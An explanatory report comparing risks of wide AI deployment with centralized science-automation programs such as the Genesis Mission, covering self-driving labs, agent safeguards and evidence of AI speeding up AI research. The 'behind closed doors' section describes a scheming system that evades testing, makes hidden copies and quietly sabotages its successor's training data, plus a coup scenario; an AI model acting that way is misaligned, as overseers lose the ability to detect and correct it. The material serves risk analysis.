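# Risks of wide AI deployment and of centralized programs to automate science

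## What is being compared

Wide deployment is the release of AI systems to many independent users and firms for their own purposes. A central science program is a government-directed effort that combines AI models, computing, data and laboratories to automate research. Most people encounter AI through wide deployment. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, reports that at least 700 million people used the leading systems every week by early 2026. Central science programs are newer and involve far fewer people. The best known is the US Genesis Mission, which *NASA Joins Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI-Driven Discovery* (Taveau, 2026) describes as a national effort to apply AI to complex scientific and engineering problems. Both can injure people, spread errors and give malicious people new tools, but they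 do so in different ways, and a safeguard that works well for one may do nothing for the other.

### An office and a laboratory

Suppose an insurance company pays for a commercial AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. A claims clerk asks it to sort the week's letters, update the customer records and draft replies. The agent needs a login to the mail system and the customer database, and perhaps to the payments software. The insurer did not build the underlying model and cannot look inside it. Many other firms rent the same model and connect it to quite different systems. The clerk can stop only her own agent, and probably no one, including the developer, has a full list of what the others are connected to.

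The University of California, Berkeley and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory run the A-Lab, an automated laboratory (or self-driving laboratory) in which software chooses experiments and machines carry them out. Sisson (2026) describes a night there in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*. Robots mix powders, bake them and scan the product with X-rays. The results of each experiment decide the next without a person approving each step, which is called a closed loop. When a rack jams or a sample spills, the work stops and a graduate student gets an alert, logs in from bed and looks through the cameras.

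It is easy to overestimate how much the AI decides in a self-driving laboratory. *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer part of the A-Lab, a nitrogen-filled glovebox for materials that air would ruin. The researchers were looking for lithium compounds that conduct ions well, for use in batteries. One AI agent looked for odd results, guessed at a cause and proposed a follow-up test, while two others looked for patterns across all the samples. The robots made 352 samples. The agents' proposals improved modestly, with one of the first 75 samples they proposed combining good conductivity with high purity, compared with four of the last 75. The two pattern-finding agents could choose only a sample's composition, and a fixed rule set the furnace temperature at three-quarters of the ingredients' average melting point. The agent that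 looked for odd results could also change the temperature. People still sealed the samples by hand before each X-ray scan.

"Autonomous" in this field usually means autonomous within limits that people set. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) let an agent submit measurement jobs, interpret the data and flag failed experiments within such limits. They add that a laboratory becomes autonomous only when people can trust the agent to act on hardware unsupervised and the agent can recognize when to defer to a human.

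All three agents in the glovebox experiment ran on GPT-5, a commercial model from OpenAI. The insurer's agent could have run on the same model.

### Four kinds of failure

An accident is harm that nobody intended, whether from a faulty model, faulty equipment or a faulty procedure. A mild example is the A-Lab, where the harm was to the scientific record and everyone involved wanted the right answer. In 2023 its researchers reported in *Nature* that the laboratory had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside scientists doubted that the materials were new and that the X-ray data had been read correctly. About two years later, in *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand. They confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, found four inconclusive, and explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science.

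Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of AI. For example, a swindler has a chatbot write a few hundred convincing letters to pensioners. The chatbot is working normally and writes letters as well for him as for anyone else.

Misalignment is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent went past it to the old location. The agent was competent at the game but had learned the wrong goal. Misalignment needs its own term because a system can pursue an unintended goal without causing harm, as this agent did.

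Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. It can happen without misalignment. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, imagines many AI agents competing for electricity, or for cash in a financial market, so fast that they exhaust the supply before people can step in. Each agent might be doing exactly what its owner asked. Loss of control can also be gradual. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes cases where people passively cede control as well as cases where an AI system actively undermines it. An insurer that no longer has anyone able to check its AI agent's work has passively ceded some control.

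Writers disagree about how bad things must get before they count as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, base it on whether the human operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse the unwanted outcome. They also describe a US Senate bill of September 2025 whose much looser definition covers any AI system that behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, that includes a chatbot that ignores a request for a short answer, which would make loss of control an everyday event. But a definition limited to catastrophes would leave out a case where a company cannot stop a runaway system for a day and then recovers. It seems better to count that case as loss of control and to assess separately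 how much of the damage the company can repair.

The four failures can overlap. A misaligned agent may cause an accident, and a person may deliberately instruct a system to resist shutdown, which is misuse that leads to loss of control. Distinguishing them is still useful because their remedies differ. Vetting customers may stop a poisoner, for example, but a faulty furnace valve has to be repaired.

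### Five questions that make up a risk profile

An AI system's risk profile consists of what it can affect, how many people can direct it, how many sites share the same flaw, how soon someone notices a failure, and whether anyone can undo it.

What a system can affect depends at least as much on its connections as on its intelligence. Bengio and colleagues emphasize the processes it touches, the channels through which it can act, and the actions it has permission to take. They contrast a customer-service chatbot with a system that has access to cloud computing, which might create new computing resources for itself or copy out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). For the insurer, the important decision is probably whether to let the agent send payments. In the A-Lab's glovebox, the agents can reach some powders, two furnaces and a press. King (2026), in *The Past and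 Future of AI Scientists*, warns that machines of this kind could "connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions". The danger depends a good deal on the materials in the laboratory, and the same loop of software and robots would deserve far more worry in one that handles viruses.

The number of people who can direct a system mostly affects the risk of misuse. Some of a widely deployed system's hundreds of millions of users will mean harm, and no company can interview them all. A laboratory with a dozen researchers can know each of them, which helps it prevent misuse but does not protect against a mistake they all share.

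Mistakes of that sort lead to common-cause failure, in which many sites fail at once because they share a model, platform or procedure. If an update makes a commercial model misread dates, the model will misread them at every firm that rents it. National laboratories may be better insulated for now, but sharing is a stated aim of the research programs. The Department of Energy's *DOE Announces Four National Laboratory-Led Selections to Advance Robotics and Automation* (2026) describes four projects meant to yield trained models and robot skills for reuse across laboratories. One of them, led by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, aims to let other sites deploy automation without rebuilding the complete software stack. This is sensible engineering, but it would spread a bad skill as easily as a good one. The department has evidently considered this risk, since another of the projects will compile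 a verified atlas of failures. Bengio and colleagues found only limited evidence on how often AI agents fail together.

Some errors at the A-Lab have been noticed much sooner than others. A jammed rack sets off an alert the same night, while the doubtful X-ray identifications stood in print for about two years. A jam stops the robots, but after a wrong identification the loop keeps running and uses the result to choose further experiments. Offices have the same problem. A customer who receives no payment will call, but a slightly wrong figure in a table of risks may go unnoticed until someone has a reason to recalculate it.

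How bad the worst cases are depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. The clerk can restore a deleted file from a backup but cannot take back a letter that has been sent. If a sample is spoiled, the A-Lab loses some powder and a share of a heating cycle that takes 21 hours on average, whereas the harm from an escaped pathogen may be impossible to undo. At the severe end, Gruetzemacher separates incidents where recovery would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible, and argues that preparation can make recovery possible, though still costly, in some of the second group. One of his examples is fitting energy infrastructure with a physical shutdown that only people can operate. On this view, whether harm can be undone depends partly on decisions people make years before the incident.

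### Three choices inside "wide or central"

The phrase "wide or central" mixes three choices: who controls the system, how general its abilities are, and how many copies run and where. People often talk about these as a single scale, but they can vary separately. For example, a government can run one system at a dozen sites, and a private company can keep an extremely general system inside a single building.

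Generality is the hardest of these to judge. King distinguishes an assistant that works under close human direction, an agentic system that carries out computational research over many steps, a self-driving laboratory that experiments within a defined domain, and an "AI Scientist" that combines hypothesis, experiment and interpretation. In the A-Lab's glovebox, a very general model does a narrow job. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a laboratory can be highly integrated and still mechanically narrow, and cites a study in which skill at answering scientific questions did not reliably translate into laboratory competence. A system is therefore best judged as it is currently connected, with its current tools and permissions, though a later change of permissions could bring the model's unused abilities into use.

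The table classifies four cases by the three choices. One is the commercial cloud laboratory, a business that owns instruments and runs experiments that customers submit over the internet. Another is internal deployment, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the organization, often before any public release.

| Case | Who controls it | How general it is | How many copies run where |
|---|---|---|---|
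| Public chatbot | A company sets the rules; each user gives the instructions | Very general | Vast numbers of sessions, for users almost everywhere |
| Commercial cloud laboratory | A company owns the instruments; customers choose the experiments | As broad as its instruments allow | One site or a few, with many remote customers |
| An AI company's internal research agents | The company alone | Very general | Many copies inside one organization |
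| National laboratory platform | A government agency and its laboratories | Narrow at each instrument, broader as skills carry over | Several laboratories with common software |

The chatbot is widely deployed by any measure. The cloud laboratory is harder to classify, because its machines are in a few rooms while its customers may be anywhere. Carnegie Mellon University's AI Science Foundry, a shared but non-commercial facility, shows the possible scale. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes 60,000 square feet with more than 80 major instruments, and software that turns a plain-language goal into instrument commands after a simulated check for hazards. A similar business would combine a laboratory's ability to run physical experiments with something closer to a chatbot's openness to strangers. Much of its work could be dual-use research, whose results can serve both beneficial and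 harmful ends. For example, an order to measure the toxicity of a set of compounds looks much the same whether the customer wants a safer drug or a poison.

The AI company's internal agents cause the most confusion. They write code, run experiments on models and help with automated AI research, the use of AI systems to design, build and test better AI systems. Control over them is about as concentrated as it could be, yet they belong to no national science program. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* defines loss of control in this setting as losing the reliable ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes that AI makes to code, infrastructure, evaluations or deployment, in time to prevent serious loss. The definition includes evaluations because these agents may work on the tests the company uses to judge them. The A-Lab's choice of lithium compounds,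 by contrast, cannot change how anyone oversees GPT-5. Arguments about secret, self-accelerating AI research therefore do not carry over to a materials laboratory merely because both are centralized and both automate research. Likewise, arguments about toxic gas or escaped microbes do not carry over to the company's internal agents. The arguments about internal deployment would apply fully to a government program that used its machines to improve AI itself.

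### The question and the views in dispute

This report compares wide AI deployment with centralized programs to automate science by the accidents, misuse and loss of control each makes likely, and by the oversight each needs. Some people see the greatest danger in automated research behind closed doors, where a few insiders might miss or hide a failure that matters to everyone. Others see it in wide deployment, where nobody can watch every use. Some argue that one supervised program would be safer than many independent ones, while critics reply that a single program can repeat the same mistake everywhere. King, who is enthusiastic about automated science, lists concentrated scientific power and automated error among its risks. Others doubt that loss of control deserves so much attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds such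 scenarios only weakly plausible and warns that overestimating them could draw regulators away from more immediate and measurable harms, though it also supports continued monitoring. These views lead to different predictions about laboratory accidents, failures that affect many sites at once, past incidents, and who could notice and stop a failure.

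## The Genesis Mission and other national programs to automate science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on 24 November 2025. The White House's *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) describes the goal as a "unified, closed-loop AI platform" that would join the Department of Energy's supercomputers and datasets. Read literally, this means something like the A-Lab on a national scale, where a result from one laboratory determines what another tries next. A year later the program is much looser, consisting mostly of research projects at universities and national laboratories, along with some shared software and a few large machines that an AI agent can operate with a person's approval.

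### What the order asks for

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), the full text of the order, directs the Secretary of Energy to set up an American Science and Security Platform. The platform would use the national laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services. Its data would include federal collections, companies' proprietary data, open datasets and synthetic data generated by the Department of Energy's computers. These data would train separate foundation models (large models that people can adapt to many tasks) for different sciences. AI agents would search through possible designs, judge experimental results and carry out routine steps of research. The platform would also include physical tools for "autonomous and AI-augmented experimentation and manufacturing".

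*National Initiative for Science, National Security, and Innovation*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, sketches how separate agents might work together to handle background knowledge, hypotheses, simulations, experiment design and a self-driving laboratory. If a chemist wanted a cheaper catalyst, for example, one agent might collect the literature on similar compounds, another suggest a variant, and a third simulate it before the laboratory agent had a robot make it.

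The order's deadlines are less ambitious than its language. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, 90 days to identify computing resources and 120 days to choose the first datasets and models. For automated laboratories, the part of the platform that matters most for physical accidents, the order requires only a review, within 240 days, of which federal facilities could do AI-directed experiments. Within 270 days, the Secretary was to "seek to demonstrate" a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge. The Secretary must also report to the president every year on the platform's status, users, results and partnerships, but the order does not require these reports to cover accidents or near misses.

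An executive order can assign duties to federal agencies, but it cannot create new funding or new legal authority. *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) points out that the Genesis Mission order gives specific tasks only to the Department of Energy, so the participation of other agencies will probably depend on Congress. The order repeatedly makes its provisions subject to available appropriations. Darío Gil, the Department's under secretary for science and the mission's director, told Axios (*Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push*, 2026) that for the work to last, Congress must appropriate more money for research and pass a bipartisan law codifying the mission. Without such a law, a later president could revoke the order.

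### The first year's projects and money

The Department of Energy chose its first large group of projects in July 2026, from more than 5,000 proposals. Its *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) lists 278 projects, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofit organizations four. In October, the Department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) added 12 larger "Phase II" awards, worth $159 million in total, and six smaller "Phase I" projects. The Department counts 297 projects in the first-year cohort, although the two announcements add up to 296.

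The October announcement also calls AI "Super Intelligence", a change of name that does not imply the systems outperform people. Berkeley Lab's *Super Intelligence for Particle Accelerators Gets Another Boost* explains that the term means what people commonly call artificial intelligence.

Most of the 297 projects are probably feasibility studies. According to slides from the Department of Energy, a Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 over nine months. The team designs one research workflow that uses AI and measures whether the AI helps, and after about six months the Department decides whether the team may compete for more. A Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. The Department offered $293 million for the whole competition, which would cover only a couple of dozen large awards among 278. The largest project selected in July was a three-year, $60 million project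 to speed up the delivery of nuclear facilities and reduce their operating costs. The Department also cautioned in its July announcement that selection for negotiations does not commit it to fund anything.

*US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026) reported that several federal agencies were contributing to the mission. The Department's announcements account for a small part of the $5 billion. It awarded $320 million in December 2025 and offered the $293 million in the spring. Even if the $159 million from October is additional to both, the total is $772 million, or about 15 percent. The rest may come from other agencies, later years, or existing programs now counted as part of Genesis.

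*Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank IFP, traces most of the mission's money to the Department of Energy's regular annual appropriations, especially those of its Office of Science, which has a budget of around $8 billion a year. A 2025 budget law added $150 million for civilian work and $115 million for the agency that maintains the country's nuclear weapons. In his 2027 budget request, the president did not directly ask for money for the mission.

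This has led to a dispute over whether Genesis takes money from other research. Interviewed for *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Gil pushed back on reports that his office was diverting research funds. He may be right that no one has canceled a particular grant to pay for Genesis. But unless the science budget grows, funding Genesis leaves the Office of Science with less money for other work, though that work might have been AI research anyway.

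Gil's larger ambition is an "Internet of Science". *The Genesis Mission*, an account of the Department's plans by the consultancy Everglade, describes it as a network in which AI agents connect instruments, computers and datasets. The network is compared to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which grew from four sites in 1969 to more than a hundred in 1977. Under these plans, the agents would eventually "create and act on their own".

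### How much the projects automate

The Multi-Office Accelerator Team (MOAT) has made the best-documented attempt under Genesis to let AI operate a large machine. Its successor, MOAT-Core, won one of the October awards. MOAT's software, Osprey, started at the Advanced Light Source in Berkeley, a particle accelerator whose circling electrons give off bright X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations. The control system has over 230,000 readings and settings. A mistake that interrupts the beam stops dozens of experiments for at least half an hour, and a worse one can damage hardware.

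*Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments at a Large-Scale User Facility* (Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that carried out a task at a particle accelerator that comes up too rarely for anyone to have written a program for it. Some of the accelerator's magnets have an adjustable gap, and the agent was used to test whether the beam's size at a given gap depends on whether the gap is opening or closing. The user asked in plain English for the largest and smallest gaps of the previous three days, and for a script to move each magnet between those two positions and back, with 30 settings, a five-second wait at each and five measurements of the beam. The agent planned the work, found the right variables, retrieved the old values, wrote and ran the code, and plotted the results. The direction made no significant difference. The measurements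 took about an hour, but the preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours.

Hellert and colleagues call this autonomous. The agent did a great deal, but a person chose the question and specified the measurements, and an operator had to approve any command that would change a setting on the machine. This was not a closed loop, because the agent did not use the result to choose another experiment. *Osprey* (2025), which describes the software, adds that people can modify the plan before it runs and that fixed operating boundaries block unauthorized changes. The agents in the A-Lab's glovebox have more freedom, but their mistakes would mostly just spoil powder.

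Osprey has since spread quickly. According to a Department of Energy page, it is installed at eight facilities and seven national laboratories now develop it together, but the page also refers to what it will do "once fully deployed". Fermilab, which has one of the test machines, describes MOAT's AI systems as still in the early stages of development. The October award expands the project to 16 institutions. Berkeley Lab plans for it to cover more accelerators, help design new ones, and connect to digital twins, which are simulations kept in step with data from a real machine. The Department's stated aim is for the platform to "autonomously run and design particle accelerators". So far the team has shown that an agent can carry out a long procedure once an operator approves it, but running an accelerator without that approval is still only planned.

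Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, has a similar X-ray source, the Advanced Photon Source, where AI agents already help with calibration, measurement and data analysis. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives practical advice based on that experience, much of it about limiting what an agent controls. It recommends giving the agent a single command for taking images at certain positions, so that it doesn't have to control the motors, shutters and detectors separately. Software should reject a second command to an instrument that is already busy, because an agent may send several at once. Engineers should build physical safety limits into the equipment or its control software rather than rely on the agent to respect them. A person should be able to override the agent immediately. The system should also be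 able to wait for an operator's approval before any action that changes an instrument's state or can't be undone.

Other projects automate the thinking more than the handling of materials. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes agents that run complex simulations from start to finish. Their errors waste computer time and may mislead someone, but cannot cause a spill. Many of the October awards are also for computation, such as a simulation of a fusion device and the design of enzymes and microchips. A project on "autonomous discovery in catalysis", led by SLAC (2026), a national laboratory in California, may involve more laboratory work. It has only just received funding, so it has no results yet.

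A survey of research workflows across the Department gives some broader evidence of how much is automated. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which builds shared tools for Genesis, conducted the survey. At a public meeting in April, ModCon (2026) reported that some teams had implemented the entire research cycle, from question to report, but most were working on a subset of the steps. The Department's challenge on autonomous laboratories is one of 21 topics in the main funding competition.

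The Livermore slides include recommendations from a working meeting on Genesis agents for four levels of caution. An agent that searches the literature needs little more than a log of its actions, a cost limit and a list of permitted tools. One that interacts with instruments or other physical systems should follow a fixed protocol, have as few permissions as possible, and be subject to independent monitoring and a kill switch. People at each facility would have to put these recommendations into practice. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) treats the right balance between full automation and human involvement as an open question.

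### What "self-improving" means at the Department

The 2025 law that provided the $150 million also directs the Department to create "self-improving" AI models. Sokhansanj and Arnold give efficient chip design and new energy technologies as examples of the intended uses. These are more modest than automated AI research, which the term "self-improving" suggests to people who have read about the risks of AI.

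ModCon, whose full name repeats the law's phrase "transformational artificial intelligence models", best shows what the Department does under this heading. Zhang (2025) reported in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* that Argonne National Laboratory would receive $30 million to lead it. Argonne's *ModCon* describes the consortium as "building and deploying self-improving AI models", without much explanation. The April presentation gives a more specific example, a system called APEIRON that one of ModCon's teams built to keep scientific models up to date as new data arrive.

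A model that predicts the strength of an accelerator's pulses from the machine's settings, for example, may slowly become less accurate as parts of the machine age or someone adjusts them. This is called drift. APEIRON detects drift by comparing the predictions with the measurements, starts further training on recent data, and continues to monitor the model's performance. In April scientists could already connect to the system, while deployment at scale was still in progress.

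This retraining is much closer to recalibrating an instrument than to an AI system designing its successor, because the model learns more about one machine and does not get better at building AI. *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025) notes that accelerator signals sometimes fail, and that conditions change both deliberately and by accident. The likely accident is an ordinary one, in which a system that retrains automatically could mistake a broken sensor for a real change in the machine and learn the fault. Its predictions would then match the bad readings, so it would appear to have improved.

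Genesis also has some connection to AI research. The order expresses hope for "dramatic acceleration in AI development and utilization". ModCon is building software to coordinate thousands of language models and agents at once, and another of its teams works on AI-driven code development. The program is not equivalent to an AI company's internal research effort, but someone could later use its computing and agents for one. The law's phrase is also broad enough to cover more than correcting drift.

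### How central the program is

On paper, Genesis is quite centralized. The order makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out, gives the president's science adviser general leadership, and calls for a single secure platform with strict vetting of users. But Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026) quotes Gil as imagining both "an internet of science" and "the world's most complex and capable scientific instrument". These descriptions do not fit together well, because nobody can switch off the internet the way an operator can switch off an instrument.

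So far the Genesis Mission looks decentralized, more like the internet than a single central program. The July selections involve 342 institutions, including 157 companies, and came from applications covering all 50 states. Even the national laboratories are not entirely governmental. The Department owns Argonne, for example, but a contractor, UChicago Argonne, LLC, operates it. The American Science Cloud, through which researchers reach the shared tools, is also distributed. ModCon describes it as an environment to which the laboratories contribute tools and services, and the Livermore slides recommend against requiring everyone to use the same agent software.

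The program also depends heavily on AI companies. The Department's initial partners include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, and the teams selected in July are to receive advanced models through industry partners. The Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data* offers researchers "Genesis Skills", which are instructions for particular scientific tasks. The Department wrote them for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but other tools can read the format. The agent at the Advanced Light Source can use a model on a computer inside the control room's network or send its requests to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Some of the new supercomputers are joint projects with chip and cloud companies.

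This weakens the contrast between a central science program and wide deployment. A fault in one of these commercial models could affect an insurance office and an accelerator's control room in the same week. The consequences would differ because the accelerator has fixed limits and an operator who must approve changes, while the insurer may have neither. But the Department could not repair the model, so it would have to switch to another model or wait for the company to fix it.

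Genesis does centralize the software that connects the model to the machine. Accelerators are custom-built, and Hellert says in Berkeley Lab's account that sharing software "is not the default" among the people who run them. He expects dozens of facilities worldwide to use Osprey eventually, which would help safety improvements spread but also add a risk that a single flaw causes failures at many facilities. Central funding also lets the Department set conditions. For instance, it has introduced "agent cards", which record what an agent does, what it can access and what its limitations are. However, people who know the equipment at each facility still largely decide what an agent may access.

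### The United Kingdom, the European Union and China

Other governments have similar ambitions but have organized them differently. In the United Kingdom, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology directs the AI for Science Strategy of November 2025, which has up to £137 million in funding. That money also has to cover data, computing and training, so only part of it can go to automated laboratories. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public body that chooses its own projects, gave a dozen teams about £500,000 each for nine months to build "AI scientists" that can plan and run experiments. Each award is close in size and length to a Phase I award in the United States.

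The European Commission directs the European Union's effort, RAISE, which began as a pilot in late 2025 with €107 million from the Union's main research program. That figure does not show how much will go to robots. RAISE is meant to pool computing, data, researchers and funding across member countries. The laboratories belong to universities and national institutes, so the Commission has even less direct control over them than the US Department of Energy has over its contractors.

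China's State Council, the country's cabinet, put science first among the fields in its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. The policy calls for scientific foundation models and more intelligent research facilities, and assigns the National Development and Reform Commission to coordinate the work across ministries and provinces. It does not set a budget for laboratory automation, but this is little indication of how much China will spend, since the order that created Genesis provided no money either.

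## The view that the greatest danger lies in automating research behind closed doors

The companies that supply Genesis with AI models also use those models internally, usually before anyone else can. Some researchers consider this internal use more dangerous than the chatbots on sale or the robots in a national laboratory. The strongest version of their argument has four premises.

1. AI companies use their most capable systems inside the company first, and may never release some of them.
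2. Inside the company, these systems have wider access to code, computers and other AI systems than a customer's copy would, and few outsiders can observe what they do.
3. A growing share of their work goes into designing, training and testing the next generation of systems.
4. A flaw in one system's aims can therefore reach its successors, and can spread and grow before anyone outside the company knows about it.

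If a public chatbot behaves badly, some of its hundreds of millions of users will complain. But if this view is right, the public may not learn of a serious flaw in a system that automates research behind closed doors until the flaw is very hard to correct.

Several groups measured AI's contribution to AI research in late 2026, so that part of the argument now has data to support it. It is harder to establish whether a hidden flaw would pass from one system to the next, and the case for this still relies mostly on reasoning.

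### From Karnofsky's essays to Apollo's report

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made an early version of the argument in 2021 in a series of blog essays called *The Most Important Century*. He asked what would happen if AI could do everything people do to advance science and technology, and called such a system PASTA, for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". For most of history, he argued, more people meant more ideas, and better ideas produced the food and goods to support more people. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restart it, because anyone with enough computers can copy software. Discoveries by AI researchers would pay for more computers, which would run more AI researchers. Karnofsky put the chance of AI with effects this large at more than 10 percent by 2036 and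 about 50 percent by 2060. He also warned that such systems might develop aims of their own.

His argument covers all of science, so it would apply to a program like Genesis if the program ever automated the entire scientific process. But it has little to do with secrecy. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior, published *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by Stix, Pistillo and colleagues. The paper focuses on secrecy and narrows the subject to AI research.

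According to the report, good AI researchers are scarce and expensive, which gives companies a commercial incentive to automate their work. The first company to do so can use the gain to get further ahead. It may then prefer to keep its best system from customers, since some of them could be competitors. That system might have weaker safety limits and more permissions than a released product. It might be available to the whole company or only to a few executives, and other AI systems might also use it.

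Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use AI internally. They consider it plausible that companies apply these systems with minimal scrutiny, but say that no public evidence supports or contradicts this. So in 2025 the claim about weaker safeguards was little more than a reasonable suspicion.

### Loss of control and unchecked power

The report's loss-of-control scenario begins with a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues unintended goals while appearing to work normally. The company fails to detect this in testing and puts the system to work on AI research, perhaps even safety research. This work gives the system access to computers, code and training methods, which it uses to establish itself across the company's infrastructure, make hidden copies of itself and change how the company trains the next model. That model becomes the new automated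 researcher, and the cycle repeats. Each time, development speeds up and people follow less of it, until they can hardly intervene.

The change to the training process could look routine. Suppose a company asks its AI system to remove bad examples from its successor's training data. The system deletes 40,000 examples, including most of those that would have taught the successor to report its own mistakes. A reviewer checks 200 of the deletions, finds that nearly all were bad examples, and approves the rest.

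In the report's other scenario, the AI does what it is told. A company automates its research, pulls far ahead of its competitors and builds up economic and analytical power that outsiders do not know about. Over time this power could rival a state's, without the courts, elections and legislatures that constrain a state. If the company also lacks effective internal checks, a small group or even one person could use its AI to attempt a coup against a government.

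This would be misuse, and better-aligned AI would not prevent it. If anything, a perfectly obedient system would be more useful to the plotters than an unreliable one. A large research lead is far from enough for a coup, though, because plotters also need people or machines that can take physical control. Losing control of the AI requires fewer events outside the company, but it depends on a scheming system passing the company's tests.

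### The evidence that AI speeds up AI research

The most direct evidence is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Their main measure, an index that combines many benchmark results into one score, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

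The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other developers' models. The research group Epoch AI also found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Software can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes it easier to train models on them. This concentration is less reassuring because AI research involves so much programming.

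The assessment also shows how little outsiders can see. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information and, according to METR, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of a report that Anthropic wrote in August. The public version said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private figures.

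Looking only at released models could also give the wrong impression of the pace of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models are compatible with a single jump and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but that this reading is untenable once Anthropic's internal models are included. This supports the claim that the company uses its most capable systems internally first.

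An earlier review by METR (2026) may offer the best support for the worry about secrecy. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed in May but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR was persuaded largely by evidence from after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself, METR would have had no such public record to check.

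By November, METR's evaluators were less reassuring. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is met if progress is twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's public report that the company has crossed this threshold. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Anthropic said in the filing for its share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

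#### Research abilities

METR's other November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), estimates the time horizon of public models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. The best public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

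The trend in AI time horizons seems more reliable than the estimated horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A tenfold increase in the horizon can also represent quite different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statistician Fithian (2026), reanalyzed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

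#### Pretraining loss

Two days after that report, OpenAI's chief scientist published internal data on a much simpler quantity. In Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the subject is pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. To score a model, researchers give it text it has not seen and record the probability it assigned to each word or fragment that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called loss, is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

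$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

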